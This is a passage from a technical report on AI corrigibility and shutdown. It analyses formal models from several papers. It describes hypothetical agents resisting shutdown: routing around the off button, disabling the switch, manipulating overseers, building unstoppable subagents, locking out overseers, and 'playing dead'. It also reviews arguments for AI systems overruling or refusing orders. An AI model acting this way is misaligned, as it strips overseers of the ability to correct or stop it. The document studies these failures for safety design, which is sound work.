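Adding a shutdown button alone doesn't help, because the faulty agent ignores the instruction to shut down if it still expects a large reward from continuing. But if the programmers hard-code the agent to shut down when told to, the person can recommend the safe action and then order shutdown if the agent takes the risky one. A working agent scores 1 and a faulty one shuts down and scores 0, for an average of +0.9.

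A hard-coded agent obeys any request that reaches it, but it still has a reason to prevent requests from reaching it. If the faulty agent can find a route that avoids the point where the button works, it takes that route, and the result is again −2.5.

The theorems about the off-switch game do not cover the faulty agent because they assume that the agent's beliefs about the person's reward are correct given the evidence. An agent with a sign error never comes closer to the truth, however much it observes. Carey notes that a mistaken prior (the agent's starting beliefs) causes the same problem. To avoid it, the designers would have to make the agent uncertain about everything that could matter, which is not computationally feasible, and implement this without bugs. Carey argues for systems that follow shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works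 correctly. This is a good argument for making obedience a separate requirement. Such a module can also contain bugs, but engineers can check it far more easily than an agent's entire picture of human values.

### Guessing how people respond to manipulation

A value-learning agent can also go wrong even when its reward function is right. In Example 26 by Carey and Everitt, a person is equally likely to want an agent to carry out option 1, carry out option 2, or shut down. The person gets +1 if the agent carries out the option they want, −1 if it carries out one they don't want, and 0 if it is off. The agent can also manipulate the person, which distorts what they ask for but gives them a small extra benefit whenever the agent stays on.

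The agent doesn't know exactly how the distortion works. For example, if the choices are arranged in a circle, manipulation might shift the person's answer by one place or by two. An agent that knows the size of the shift can undo it and recover what the person really wants.

| Agent | Manipulation shifts answers by one | Manipulation shifts answers by two |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulates and assumes a shift of one | about +2/3 | about −2/3 |
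| Manipulates and assumes a shift of two | about −2/3 | about +2/3 |
| Does not manipulate, and obeys | +2/3 | +2/3 |

An agent that correctly guesses which kind of person it has always does what they want. The person gets slightly more than +1 in two cases out of three and 0 in the third, when they want the agent off. An agent that guesses wrong carries out an unwanted option in two cases out of three and shuts down in the third, when the person wants it on. The same policy is shutdown aligned with one kind of person and harmful to the other, whereas the honest, obedient agent doesn't need to know which kind it has.

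The example is less damning than the table suggests, because the outcome depends on the size of the extra benefit. Carey and Everitt's payoff formula sets this benefit at 1. The agent then manipulates whenever it is more than 50% sure of its guess, but a wrong guess leaves the person at 0, no worse off than if the agent were off. A wrong guess leaves the person at the published −2/3 only if the extra benefit is tiny, and a value learner would then manipulate only if it was almost certain of its guess. With a benefit of 0.1, it would have to be more than 95% sure, and a wrong guess would leave the person at −0.6. Serious harm therefore requires an agent that is both very confident and wrong, like the one with the sign error.

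Carey and Everitt give conditions that guarantee a CIRL agent is shutdown aligned. The agent must be able to work out the person's values with certainty, know everything the person sees, and fully control whether it shuts down. The person must also never ask it to shut down when staying on would be better. An agent that met all these conditions would have little need for the request, because it could already work out whether shutting down was best.

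### When an aligned agent has to obey

The "no indiscriminate shutdown" condition comes from Theorem 10 by Carey and Everitt. The theorem gives four conditions under which a shutdown-aligned agent has to let the human make an accurate request and then follow it:

1. The agent is not always off.
2. The agent's decision to shut down or stay on always takes effect.
3. Whatever the agent has observed, if the human may be asking for shutdown or may have failed to be vigilant, then shutdown may be the better option.
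4. The agent is cautious.

A shutdown-aligned agent that meets these conditions is weakly shutdown instructable, so it obeys every request that actually arises. This result depends mainly on the third condition, which implies that an agent ignoring a request would have some chance of staying on when it should have stopped. Shutdown alignment allows no such chance, so the agent has to stop.

The manipulate-invert chatbot escapes because it fails the third condition. When a user it has manipulated asks it to stop, the chatbot is certain that the user benefits from continuing to talk.

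The third condition is very demanding because it must hold for every policy the agent could adopt. The agent must have no way, honest or dishonest, of finding out that a request is mistaken. A personal assistant with access to ten years of its owner's messages might well have a way. The better an agent understands people, the less likely it is to meet the condition, and fully updated deference is what happens when it no longer does. The second condition is also restrictive, since it rules out subagents that keep running and people who unplug the agent.

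The theorem also assumes that the agent is perfectly shutdown aligned. The agent that was 99.9% confident in its task accepted a small chance of harm because the expected value was high. If the task is harmful and the overseer can see this, that agent stays on when it should stop. It is therefore not shutdown aligned, and the theorem does not guarantee that it will obey.

The formula for the third condition also has a problem, because it compares shutdown with what the agent will actually do. A shutdown-aligned agent is already off whenever being off would be better, so imposing shutdown can never improve on its behaviour. Under a literal reading of the formula, the agent can meet the condition only if nobody ever asks it to stop. The theorem is informative only if the formula instead compares shutting down with staying on.

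### When neither side knows everything

The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption and find that even an agent with the same goal as a perfectly rational human may do best by not waiting for approval.

In one example, an agent has code for deleting files. The code is compatible with only one version of an operating system, either 1.0 or 2.0. The agent knows which version the code is compatible with, and the human knows which version the computer runs. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

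| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the human has to decide without knowing which version the code suits. A human on version 1.0 refuses the code because it is worth −1 on average, while a human on version 2.0 allows it because it is worth +2, so the overall average is +1. The agent does better by running code for version 1.0 at once and waiting only when the code is for version 2.0. This raises the average to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75, the best the two can do without talking to each other.

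This agent is shutdown aligned, because on either version the human expects a better outcome with the agent on than off. It is not obedient, because half the time it goes ahead without asking. On a computer running version 2.0, some of that code is worth −1, and the human would have stopped the agent if they had known.

Communication can remove the conflict. If the agent could tell the human which version the code suits, the human could approve only matching code, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove in general that if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can make the decision alone. They also show that partial remedies can make the agent defer less often, whether they give the human more information, give the agent less, or allow only limited messages. A designer therefore can't assume that an agent will defer more to a better-informed overseer.

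### Who should decide

The case for letting agents judge when to stop is partly practical. Shutdown instructability requires constant supervision, but software that defends a hospital's network at night can't wait for someone to wake up. People also make mistakes, and a surgical robot shouldn't freeze in the middle of an operation because a nurse pressed a button by accident.

The main objection to such agents is that an agent relying on its own judgement offers no protection when that judgement is wrong, which is when people want a shutdown button. Even correct values may not be enough. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, considers an agent that has a benevolent goal, regards that goal as settled, and sees no value in being corrected. The chance that people will overrule it can only lower its expected success, so it gains by reducing that chance. A goal of human welfare forbids it to kill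 people, but does little to protect the few who can overrule it. If 100 of 8 billion people hold that power, a goal that counts everyone's welfare equally gives them one 80-millionth of the total weight. Clark's argument does not apply to an agent that is uncertain about its goal or expects oversight to improve its decisions.

People can use the agent's judgement alongside their own. Suppose that in the running example the overseer and the agent each misjudge 5% of tasks, independently of each other. The following table, original to this report, compares three arrangements. The last column shows the results if the agent has learned the wrong values and judges every task to be good.

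| Who can stop the task | Agent misjudges 5% of tasks | Agent takes every task to be good |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agent | +0.40 | −1 |
| Only the overseer | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| Either of them | +0.45 | +0.40 |

Letting either the human or the agent stop the task is at least as good as the alternatives in both columns. The advantage would shrink if the two tended to make the same mistakes, and the arrangement doesn't suit the surgical robot, where stopping at the wrong moment is dangerous. When stopping is safe, the agent can decide to stop and still be obedient, since obedience forbids it to continue after a shutdown request but doesn't forbid it to stop without one.

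## Agents that carry out harmful commands

An agent that stops whenever its overseer asks can still do great harm if the overseer wants it to carry on. Obedience, as Carey and Everitt define it, covers only requests to shut down, and the five desiderata add that the agent should otherwise pursue the goal its programmers gave it. Neither restricts what people may use the agent for. For this reason, Nayebi called corrigibility an "amoral" safety target in 2025, then changed "amoral" to "universally neutral" in a 2026 revision.

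### Mistaken, inattentive and malicious overseers

An overseer may approve a harmful action because they misjudge it, because they aren't paying attention, or because they want the harm.

A mistaken overseer considers the request and reaches the wrong answer. An agent that knows more can point out the error, and one that suspects a slip can ask the overseer to confirm. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) analyses a robot designed to preserve people's power to achieve their goals. Because its model of people allows for mistakes, this robot has a reason to ask for confirmation, unlike a robot whose objective ignores them. Confirmation works well against slips. If an overseer presses the wrong button 5% of the time and the errors are independent, asking twice cuts mistaken approvals to 0.25%. But an overseer with a false belief about the action will probably give the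 same wrong answer twice.

An inattentive overseer approves requests without considering them. In the running example, where the task is equally likely to be worth +1 or −3, approving everything gives the human −1 on average. Explaining the risks doesn't help someone who won't read the explanation, so the agent has to get their attention or limit itself to safer work.

A malicious overseer is the hardest case for the formal definitions, because U measures only the overseer's utility. Suppose a fraudster uses an agent to send scam messages, which are worth +1 to the fraudster and −3 to the victims. The agent would stop if asked, but the fraudster has no reason to ask, since having it off is worth 0. The agent is therefore obedient and cautious, its overseer is vigilant, and the policy counts as beneficial, with an average U of +1.

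A designer could redefine U to include the victims' welfare. Continuing would then be worth −2, and a vigilant overseer would have to stop the agent. The fraudster won't stop it, so the agent would fail the definition. To meet the definition, the agent would have to persuade the fraudster to stop it, or decide for itself to stop. Either way, the designer would need to specify everyone's welfare well enough for the agent to act on it, and corrigibility was supposed to provide safety without such a specification.

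### Nayebi's five scores

Nayebi's design strongly guarantees deference but can still allow an assistant to follow harmful commands. In a single round, the assistant observes something about the world and may send the human a message. It then either disables its off switch and takes an action, switches itself off, or proposes the action and waits for the human to reply "on" or "off".

The assistant maximises a weighted sum of five scores. The weights in this table are an original example.

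| Score | How it works | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once, −1 for switching itself off | 17 |
| Switch access | 0 if the off switch is as likely to work as before, negative otherwise | 11 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if everything the assistant says is true, −1 otherwise | 10 |
| Low impact | 0 for no effect on a set of side goals, down to −1 | 9 |
| Task reward | What the outcome is worth to the human, here between −2 and +2 | 1 |

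The weights have to be far enough apart that a lower score can never outweigh a higher one. If α₁ to α₅ are the weights in order, B is the largest size the task reward can have, and c is the smallest impact penalty other than zero, Nayebi requires

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅,

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅,

α₄ > 2Bα₅/|c|.

The weights in the table meet these conditions if B is 2 and c is −0.5.

Theorem 1 states that an assistant with such weights always waits. The proof shows that the worst result of waiting is still better than the best result of doing anything else. If the assistant waits but also lies, has the greatest possible impact, and gets the worst possible task reward, its total is 17 − 10 − 9 − 2 = −4. If it acts at once or switches itself off, its total is at most −17 + 10 + 2 = −5.

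The same method works for the lower scores. An assistant that waits and lies gets at most 17 − 10 + 2 = 9, while one that waits and tells the truth gets at least 17 + 10 − 9 − 2 = 16. Among truthful messages, one with an impact penalty of −0.5 gives at most 24.5, and one with no penalty gives at least 25. The task reward therefore affects only the choice between truthful messages that have no impact.

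The deference score penalises the assistant for acting at once or switching itself off, because either would prevent the human from deciding whether it should act. Without the penalty for switching itself off, an assistant that expected a bad outcome could shut down, violating the desideratum that forbids an agent to cause its own shutdown.

In the original off-switch game, a robot waits for the human's decision only if it expects that decision to be worth the wait, so a confident robot with an unreliable overseer acts at once. Nayebi's assistant waits no matter how unreliable the human is or what either of them knows. Its deference is therefore much more dependable, but it will also wait for an overseer whose decisions are consistently terrible, and then carry out those decisions.

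Nayebi says the low-impact score is meant to stop irreversible actions that the human has *not* explicitly approved, so it isn't intended to block harmful actions that the human has approved. The formula leaves unclear whether the score counts the effects of approved actions, because it uses the assistant's beliefs after the human has replied. If it did count them, the assistant would have a reason to word its messages so that the human refused. That would prevent some harm, but the assistant would be subtly steering the human.

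The guarantee tolerates small errors. For an assistant with imperfectly learned scores and imperfect planning, Theorem 2 bounds the chance that it acts without approval, switches itself off, lies, or has an avoidable impact. With the example weights, a combined error of 0.01 gives a bound of about 3%. In the revised version, Nayebi cautions that the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models, and suggests using them as a guide to what developers need to measure.

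### Corrigibility without benefit, and benefit without corrigibility

Nayebi uses the same game to prove Proposition 2, the independence of corrigibility and benefit, by giving an example of each without the other.

In Nayebi's example of corrigibility without benefit, the action is worth −2 to the human and turning the assistant off is worth −1, but the overseer always replies "on". In line with Theorem 1, the assistant waits, sends a truthful message with as little impact as possible, and carries out the action once the overseer approves. The human gets −2 even though the assistant meets every desideratum that applies to a single round.

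Nayebi gives an example of benefit without corrigibility in which the action is worth a small positive amount, such as 0.5, and switching the assistant off is worth 0. The assistant says nothing, disables its off switch and acts. The human gains 0.5 but loses control of the assistant. Nayebi also counts the assistant's silence as a failure to provide truthful information, although the truthfulness score would give silence +1. This inconsistency doesn't affect the result, because disabling the switch is enough to make the assistant incorrigible.

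According to the proof, the loss of 2 occurs because the overseer isn't vigilant. But the example also violates caution, because shutting the assistant down would leave the human at −1, below the neutral level. Changing one condition at a time separates the two causes.

| Value of having the assistant off | Overseer | Result for the human | Condition that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Always says "on" | −2 | Vigilance and caution |
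| 0 | Always says "on" | −2 | Vigilance |
| −1 | Vigilant | −1 | Caution |
| 0 | Vigilant | 0 | None |

Nayebi's example is therefore cleaner if the value of being off is set to 0. Shutdown is then harmless, and the human still loses 2 only because the overseer approves something they should have refused. The third row shows that a vigilant overseer is not enough either. They correctly switch the assistant off but still lose 1, because both options are bad.

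Nayebi's example shows that the original desiderata do not guarantee benefit. Shutdown instructability already requires vigilance and caution, which exclude the assistant in the first three rows, so the example is not a counterexample to it.

### Shifting the burden to the overseer

Proposition 3 restores the guarantee of benefit by adding assumptions that the example did not meet. If the overseer is vigilant and shutdown does no harm on average, the human's expected utility from Nayebi's assistant is at least 0. Theorem 1 establishes obedience, the two assumptions provide vigilance and caution, and the result then follows from Carey and Everitt's Proposition 6.

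The resulting inequality is the same as Carey and Everitt's, but the overseer is now responsible for vigilance instead of the agent. If the overseer approves everything, the assumption about the overseer is false, but Nayebi's assistant still meets its own requirements. The method in *Corrigibility Transformation* ensures that the agent shuts down on request, but the designer's original goal must already provide for keeping the human informed and making shutdown harmless.

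Nayebi calls the vigilance assumption mild. How mild it is depends on the work. Suppose that in the running example the overseer properly examines a fraction q of the requests and approves the rest without looking. The average is

q × 0.5 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 1.5q − 1,

so the human breaks even only if the overseer examines at least two thirds of the requests. If nine in ten tasks are good, on the other hand, an overseer who approves everything still averages +0.6. The assumption is most demanding where the work is dangerous, which is also where people most need the guarantee.

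The design may also make it harder for the human to stay vigilant. In the version with many rounds, acting without approval counts as a failure in every round, so the assistant has to ask about each action. A person who has approved 400 harmless requests in a morning is unlikely to read the next one carefully. Nayebi also gives a bound on the human's benefit over many rounds. It guarantees a benefit only if the worst-case task utility is at least as large as the most a single round can be worth, and few real jobs would meet that condition.

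### When disobedience serves people better

An agent that corrects for its overseers' mistakes might serve them better than one that follows every order. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car, which should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow but shouldn't let a child accidentally switch it to manual.

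In one model, a person repeatedly gives a robot orders, and the robot decides whether to obey each one. Both want the same outcome, but only the person knows how much each outcome is worth. The robot has to learn this from the orders, which are sometimes wrong. The probability of an order is proportional to exp(value/β), where value is the worth of the ordered action and β measures how error-prone the person is. When β is close to 0, the person almost always gives the best order, and as β grows, the orders become more random.

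In the running example, if β = 2, the level that Milli and colleagues use in their simulations, the person orders a good task 62% of the time and a harmful one 18% of the time. A robot that starts out 50% sure that the task is good becomes 77% sure once it hears the order. Carrying out the task then has an expected value of about +0.09, so the robot obeys. If it starts out only 40% sure, the order raises this to 69%, but the expected value is about −0.22, so the robot does better to refuse.

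Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that has a correct model and acts on its best estimate of the person's preferences never does worse, on average, than a blindly obedient one. They also prove that blind obedience is the best policy if and only if the person is perfectly rational (Theorem 3). The more mistakes people make, the more the robot can eventually gain by overruling them, although it learns their preferences more slowly because their orders are less informative.

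These results depend on the robot having the right model. Milli and colleagues ran simulations in which the person's preferences depended on ten features of each action. Robots whose models left out some of the features disobeyed too often, and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. For example, a delivery robot whose model includes speed and cost but not noise might treat an order to use the quiet route as a mistake. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than necessary but still did better than a blindly obedient one.

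A robot can partly check whether its model is missing features. Milli and colleagues have the robot obey every order for an initial period, ten orders in their experiments, while it calculates how often it would have followed a person's first order if free to choose. With the estimation method they recommend, a robot with a good model should nearly always follow that order. If it often wouldn't have, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. This robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and equally well when none were. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

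This is a good argument for letting a robot overrule a person's mistakes, but it doesn't address malice, because the model assumes that the person and the robot share a goal. A robot that correctly inferred a fraudster's preferences would help with the fraud by fixing errors in the scam messages.

*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) argues more broadly for machines that sometimes refuse orders, and gives examples at each level of autonomy, including a robot vacuum that refuses to continue cleaning. Its warning example is HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which overrides its crew's instructions and endangers the crew because its orders to keep the mission secret conflict with its orders to obey. The paper stresses that it means disobedience towards users, not developers, so a vacuum that refuses to clean can still accept a software update.

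### Side constraints and the risk of exceptions

Carey and Everitt treat harmful requests as a separate problem from human control. They say designers must add side constraints, which are fixed limits on what users can get the system to do, and they acknowledge that these reduce the user's control. They suggest that some kind of democratic control might be better, though a majority can make inappropriate requests too. They also point out that a controllable system makes it easier to hold its designers and users legally and morally accountable, so a user who commits fraud with it would find it harder to blame the software.

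The objection to side constraints is that an agent allowed to refuse some orders may refuse the ones meant to correct it. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) describes an agent that regards its overseer's spoken commands as part of the overseer's power to correct it, so disobeying even once would reduce that power. In one of the paper's scenarios, an AI finds a way to cut a company's shipping costs by 15% but decides not to use it, because slower deliveries might annoy customers. The AI may be right about the customers, but it has made a decision that belonged to the company.

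The objection is strongest when the exception relies on the agent's own judgement of harm. The agent in the previous section had a sign error that made it value a loss of 50 as a gain of 54. If its designers let it refuse any order it considers very harmful, it will refuse an order to stop, because it calculates that stopping would forgo a gain of 54. The exception would therefore prevent the designers from correcting the kind of error that the stop order was meant for.

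A narrow rule, such as a ban on helping to make nerve gas, carries much less of this risk. Refusing to give someone the recipe doesn't make an agent any harder to switch off or retrain. The agent could still misapply the rule, but people could then correct it.

### Accepting shutdown without obeying every order

Designers can require an agent to obey every order to stop without requiring it to obey every order to act. Thorstad treats accepting shutdown as a narrower goal than corrigibility, one that leaves out the requirements to avoid deception and to repair safety measures. Carey and Everitt's obedience condition is similarly narrow, since an agent could satisfy it while refusing every task its overseer offered.

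This works because wrongly refusing to stop is worse than wrongly refusing to act. In the running example, an agent that mistakenly refuses a good task leaves the human 1 worse off. An agent that mistakenly refuses to stop a harmful task leaves them 3 worse off, and they can't do anything about it. If an agent has learned entirely the wrong values and refuses everything, the human gets 0 and can replace the agent.

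Nayebi's one-round game can't represent this distinction, because the assistant can only act, wait or switch itself off. It can't stay on and decline. Adding that move wouldn't change its behaviour, because the deference score is 0 for any move other than the three it lists. With the example weights, declining would be worth at most 10 + 2 = 12, while waiting with a truthful message and no impact is worth at least 25, so the assistant would still wait and carry out whatever the overseer approved. To build an assistant that can refuse, a designer would have to give declining the same deference score as waiting, or rank a ban on certain actions above deference.

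An agent that accepts every order to stop can still be misused. A malicious overseer could order the agent to open a dam's gates, then shut it down before it could close them. Both orders would be legitimate, and the valley would still flood. Caution excludes this agent if shutdown is harmful on average, but it can't prevent a rare, well-timed shutdown from causing harm.

Retraining is a more general weakness. The informal definition requires an agent to tolerate being altered, so people who want it to do harm can first retrain it not to refuse. The agent could decline to help with this, for example by refusing to write the training data, but it couldn't resist the retraining and remain corrigible. Its refusals therefore protect the public from its users, but not from the people who control its training.

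### OpenAI's published rules on deference

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, combines broad deference with fixed limits. Its chain of command ranks "root" rules first, followed by OpenAI's system-level rules, instructions from developers who build products on the models, instructions from users, and default guidelines. A model should follow an instruction unless it conflicts with a higher-ranking one, a later instruction has replaced it, or the model suspects it is a mistake.

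The last exception covers mistaken overseers. OpenAI gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all their files. To avoid this, the model should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions where appropriate. It should also take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email, which partly protects users who aren't paying attention.

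To deal with malicious users, OpenAI's Model Spec has root-level rules that neither developers nor users can override. Most are prohibitions, including on contributing to catastrophic risks, causing direct physical harm, breaking the law and undermining the chain of command. Outside such categories, the model should obey even distasteful requests. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) says the model should refuse to help a user make a bomb but should generally agree when a user asks it to make fun of them. In a separate example, a user wants help with a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first asking for an ethical justification.

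OpenAI says that it aims to benefit humanity but doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. If it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for a very large number of people. This is similar to the argument against open-ended exceptions, and the solution is also similar. Models follow a short list of fixed prohibitions and defer to instructions everywhere else. OpenAI says that its models don't yet fully follow these rules, partly because training can't cover every situation.

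The rules limit users and developers much more than they limit OpenAI, since only OpenAI can write the root level. The company has publicly committed to some restrictions, such as never allowing its models to be used for mass surveillance. But these commitments don't limit what OpenAI, as the overseer, can make the system do, and the company could revise them.

If two root-level rules conflict, the model should default to inaction. This is usually harmless for a chatbot, because the user doesn't get an answer, but it could be the most dangerous choice for an agent halfway through moving a hospital's patient records to a new system.

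## Agents that pass because of how shutdown or incentive is defined

An agent moving a hospital's patient records may have written smaller programs to do the copying. If its overseer tells it to stop, it can shut down at once while those programs keep running. Whether it has obeyed depends on what the definition counts as shutting down. Other agents pass because a definition doesn't say how soon they have to stop, or because it tests their incentives too narrowly.

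### Theorem 6 and the heavy machinery

Soares and colleagues describe an agent that is starting a construction project and will write the software for all the heavy machinery. It could program the machines to stop safely whenever somebody presses the agent's shutdown button. Under Theorem 6, an agent with utility indifference, which makes shutdown and normal operation equally valuable to it, will not do this if doing so takes any time or resources.

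In the theorem, one of two actions is better for the agent's normal goal, U_N, by some amount ε. The other is better under the shutdown utility, U_S, by some amount δ, because it leaves the agent able to shut down fully. The agent always prefers the first action, however small ε is and however large δ is.

Suppose the project is worth 100 under U_N if the machines have no stop function, and 99.99 if the agent spends a few minutes adding one. When somebody presses the button, U_S is 0 if the machines halt and −1,000,000 if they carry on.

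| | No stop function | Stop function |
|---|---|---|
| U_N if nobody presses the button | 100 | 99.99 |
| U_S if somebody presses it | −1,000,000 | 0 |
| Correction (U_N minus U_S) | 1,000,100 | 99.99 |
| U_S plus the correction | 100 | 99.99 |

The correction fully compensates the agent for the million it loses when the machines keep running, so leaving out the stop function is better by 0.01 whether or not anybody presses the button. Without the correction, and with an even chance of a press, the agent would expect about −500,000 if it left out the stop function and about 50 if it included one, so it would include the stop function.

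The indifferent agent still turns itself off when somebody presses the button, and it does nothing to prevent the press, so it passes any test that covers only the agent's own hardware. It fails the fourth desideratum, which covers subagents. Soares and colleagues explain that this failure follows from the method, because before a press an indifferent agent has to act exactly like an agent that cares only about U_N, and that agent would take the extra 0.01.

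In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) argues that part of the problem comes from using a model in which nothing can alter the agent's utility function. Holtman's own model makes the function part of the world, so the agent has a reason to protect it, including the part that governs shutdown. However, the paper's simulations show that an agent can protect its own function and still build something that won't stop.

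In these simulations, an agent runs a car factory and scores 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. People eventually press a button to end petrol production, after which each new petrol car scores −2. The agent can build a second petrol line run by a subagent, which either accepts a stop signal or doesn't. Both kinds cost the same. An agent with no correction builds the stoppable line, but it also spends resources on lobbying people to press the button later. With an indifference correction, it stops lobbying but has no preference between the two kinds of line. With only 90% of the correction, it avoids the unstoppable line again but has a weak incentive to lobby.

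Holtman's remedy is a penalty of 10,000 in any situation where an agent pursuing the shutdown goal could no longer expect a minimum score. The agent then builds only the stoppable line. It has no reason to lobby, because the penalty doesn't depend on when people press the button. But it still waits for the press before it sends the stop signal, so the line makes ten more petrol cars before stopping.

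### Counting subagents and requiring corrigible successors

Carey and Everitt count subagents in S, so the agent that built unstoppable machines can't achieve S=0 (shutdown) when asked and therefore isn't obedient. Causal indifference would make the agent add the stop function, because adding it scores 99.99 in the world without a shutdown request and 0 in the world with one, while leaving it out scores 100 and −1,000,000. By contrast, Carey and Everitt's guarantee for ordinary utility indifference needs the assumption that the agent will still be able to obey after doing whatever its normal goal favours. Theorem 6 shows why a designer can't take this for granted.

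Counting subagents helps only if the definition covers both them and what they do. Holtman's example is a subagent that builds petrol engines but not whole cars. The shutdown goal penalises only finished petrol cars, so even the agent with the 10,000 penalty has no reason to give this subagent a stop function.

An agent can also get the same result without a subagent. It might write a program that orders steel every month, or sign a ten-year contract for monthly deliveries. Either way, steel keeps arriving after the agent is shut down, but only the program looks like a subagent. A definition that covered every lasting effect would include the contract, but it would also rule out harmless acts such as planting a tree.

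Nayebi requires every agent that the assistant creates to meet the same safety conditions in all later rounds, including the condition on creating agents, so the requirement extends to successors of successors. In the theorem for many rounds, Nayebi ensures this by defining the action of creating an agent so that the new agent inherits the assistant's five scores. This covers agents created through that action, but not programs that the assistant writes and gets somebody else to run.

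The 2025 version of the theorem also limits how much weight the assistant can give to future rewards. Its safety margins must exceed anything the assistant could gain in later rounds by committing a violation now. Let γ be the present value of a reward of 1 in the next round, and α₄ the weight on low impact. The margin that protects the low-impact score is less than α₄, while the theorem's allowance for later gains is more than 8α₄ × γ/(1 − γ). The margin can exceed the allowance only if γ is below 1/9. With the example weights used earlier for Nayebi's scores, γ must be below about 0.005. An agent that builds successors is probably working on a long project, and an agent this short-sighted would be poorly suited to one.

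Checking successors individually also has a limit. Nayebi proves that no procedure can determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules. For any computer program, someone could build an agent that does nothing while the program runs and misbehaves only if it finishes. A procedure that could predict the misbehaviour could also predict whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible. Nayebi shows that checking a fixed number of steps is feasible, but the agent might misbehave after those steps.

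An agent could still restrict itself to simple successors whose behaviour it can verify by proof, and give up the more capable ones. Nayebi thinks people are unlikely to accept this restriction in practice.

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Rubi Hudson calls a goal recursively corrigible if it is corrigible and gives an incentive to create only agents whose goals are also recursively corrigible. Hudson's method subtracts a penalty for every action that would create any other kind of agent. The penalty is larger than the range of possible scores, so a penalized action can never outscore one without the penalty. The method also lets the agent refuse updates to its corrigible helpers, which removes its reason to avoid them.

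The approach then depends entirely on the list of forbidden actions, which Hudson assumes the designer already has. Hudson suggests that, for now, the list could be actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. That list would miss ordinary control software for heavy machinery, which doesn't need a neural network.

### How much to spend on staying correctable

Putting a price on failure can prevent the endless self-checking that Soares and colleagues warn about. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an agent would fail to stop. Each check costs its project 1 and cuts the remaining chance by nine tenths. If the designers treat a failure as costing 10,000, the first check saves

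10,000 × (0.001 − 0.0001) = 9,

so it is worth doing. The next check saves only 0.9, so the agent gets on with its work. If it has to stay correctable "at all costs", the hundredth check is worth doing as well, because it still lowers the chance slightly.

A very large but finite penalty causes similar problems. Holtman considers an agent that loses 10,000 if anything changes its reward function. If the penalty is too high, the agent would divert resources to protecting itself from giant meteorites. It would also be easy to blackmail. If someone threatened to change its reward function unless it gave them two petrol cars, worth 4 in total, it would gain by handing them over as long as the threat had more than a 0.04% chance of being real.

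The designers therefore have to choose a moderate penalty, and the agent will give up its ability to shut down if it gains enough by doing so. With a penalty of 10,000 and a 50% chance of a shutdown request, it would build unstoppable machines if doing so gained it more than 5,000.

### Agents that shut down eventually

In *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, Evan Gunter and colleagues investigate whether an agent that is safe in one environment stays safe in a slightly different one. In one of their definitions, a policy is safe if it is certain to reach a shutdown state in a finite number of steps and can't leave it afterwards. The shutdown doesn't have to follow a request, so an agent that locks out its overseers for a month, finishes its work and then turns itself off would count as safe.

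Gunter and colleagues concede that eventual shutdown doesn't rule out temporary resistance, and that an agent can meet their definition even if it improperly influenced the decision to shut it down. They also show that limiting the average running time achieves little. If every step carries a 1 in N chance of shutdown, the agent shuts down after N steps on average, whatever it does in the meantime. With N = 1,000, it has a 37% chance of still running after 1,000 steps.

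The definition is meant for checking whether a small change in surroundings could make an agent unsafe when it is already known to be safe, for whatever reason. These weaknesses matter less for that purpose, but the definition would be a poor test of whether people can correct an agent in the first place.

Gunter and colleagues also describe agents that "play dead" by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown, but from which they have a small chance at each step of returning to work. They prove that an arbitrarily small change to an environment can add such a state, after which agents that perform almost optimally never truly shut down. Their theorem on stability therefore requires that no other state closely resemble shutdown. An agent that plays dead fails their definition, but it would pass a looser one that identified shutdown by a dark screen and a silent fan.

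A deadline for shutting down would exclude the agent that resists for a month. Gunter and colleagues mention that designers could count only shutdowns within five minutes of deployment, but this would also exclude any agent that worked for more than five minutes. It makes more sense to measure the deadline from the shutdown request. Carey and Everitt's model does this implicitly, because the agent's decision about whether to shut down comes immediately after the request. An agent that ignores a request on Monday therefore fails, even if it shuts down on Friday.

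Someone still has to decide how long the agent may take to shut down. If the deadline is fifteen minutes and the harmful task in the running example takes ten, the agent can finish the task, leave the human 3 worse off and shut down on time.

Nayebi suggests making late shutdown less valuable by multiplying the value of being off by 1 − L, where L rises from 0 to 1 as people lose control. If being off is worth 10, stopping when L is 0.2 gives 8 and stopping when L is 0.9 gives only 1. But in the running example being off is worth 0, so this adjustment makes no difference. If being off is worth −4, the adjustment favours delay, because stopping gives −3.2 when L is 0.2 and −0.4 when L is 0.9. A separate penalty for every minute of delay would avoid both problems.

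### Rewarding resistance for its own sake

Hudson defines a corrigible goal by the incentives it gives the agent. The definition covers any change to the goal that people send through an approved channel, including shutdown. It compares a world where these changes take effect as usual with one that is the same except that the agent is guaranteed to keep its goal, either always or in some chosen set of future situations. The goal is corrigible if the guarantee never changes which actions are best. The idea is that an agent has no reason to protect a goal it can't lose, so if the guarantee changes its best action, it was probably acting to protect its goal.

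Suppose an agent scores 10 for reaching a target. On the direct route, it has a 50% chance of receiving a shutdown request, which it obeys. It can also take a detour to press a button that blocks requests, but the delay reduces its score to 9.

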